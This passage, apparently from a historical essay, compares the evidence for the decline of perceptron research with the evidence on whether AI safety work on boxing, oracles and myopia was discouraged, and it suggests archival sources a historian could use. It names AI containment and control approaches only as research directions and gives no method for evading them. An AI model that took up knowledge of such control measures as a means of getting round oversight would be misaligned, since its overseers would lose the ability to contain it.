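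The table compares the evidence on each side.

| Kind of evidence | Neural networks | Boxing, oracles and myopia |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups that left, with dates | Widrow's group and SRI, by about 1966 | No known case |
| Funders' accounts | Two ONR officials on Rosenblatt's money | Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI, but no known refusal of a proposal to test restrictions |
| A project turned away, with documents | Werbos's method and his 1974 thesis | One commenter's recollection of an idea that friends discouraged |
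| Testimony about a critic's influence | Minsky's memory of Werbos's idea | Demski on his own leanings, Christiano on his advice about WebGPT |
| Later work that old equipment could have handled | Small back-propagation experiments, according to Papert | The counterfactual oracle and the Camera Dropbox gridworld |

The dates of departure were the most useful evidence in the perceptron case because they showed that the popular story had the order of events wrong. Denicoff's account showed the same about Rosenblatt's funding, though dated grant records would have been better evidence. For AI safety, the best evidence is in the last row, which shows that some experiments and proofs could have come earlier, but not why they didn't.

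A historian could still look for the rest of the evidence. Most of the people involved are alive, and many of their arguments are still on public forums, with dates. The rejected applications from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round, if anyone has kept them, would show whether researchers had proposed experiments on boxing, oracles or myopia. Any surviving reviews might show why the institute rejected them.
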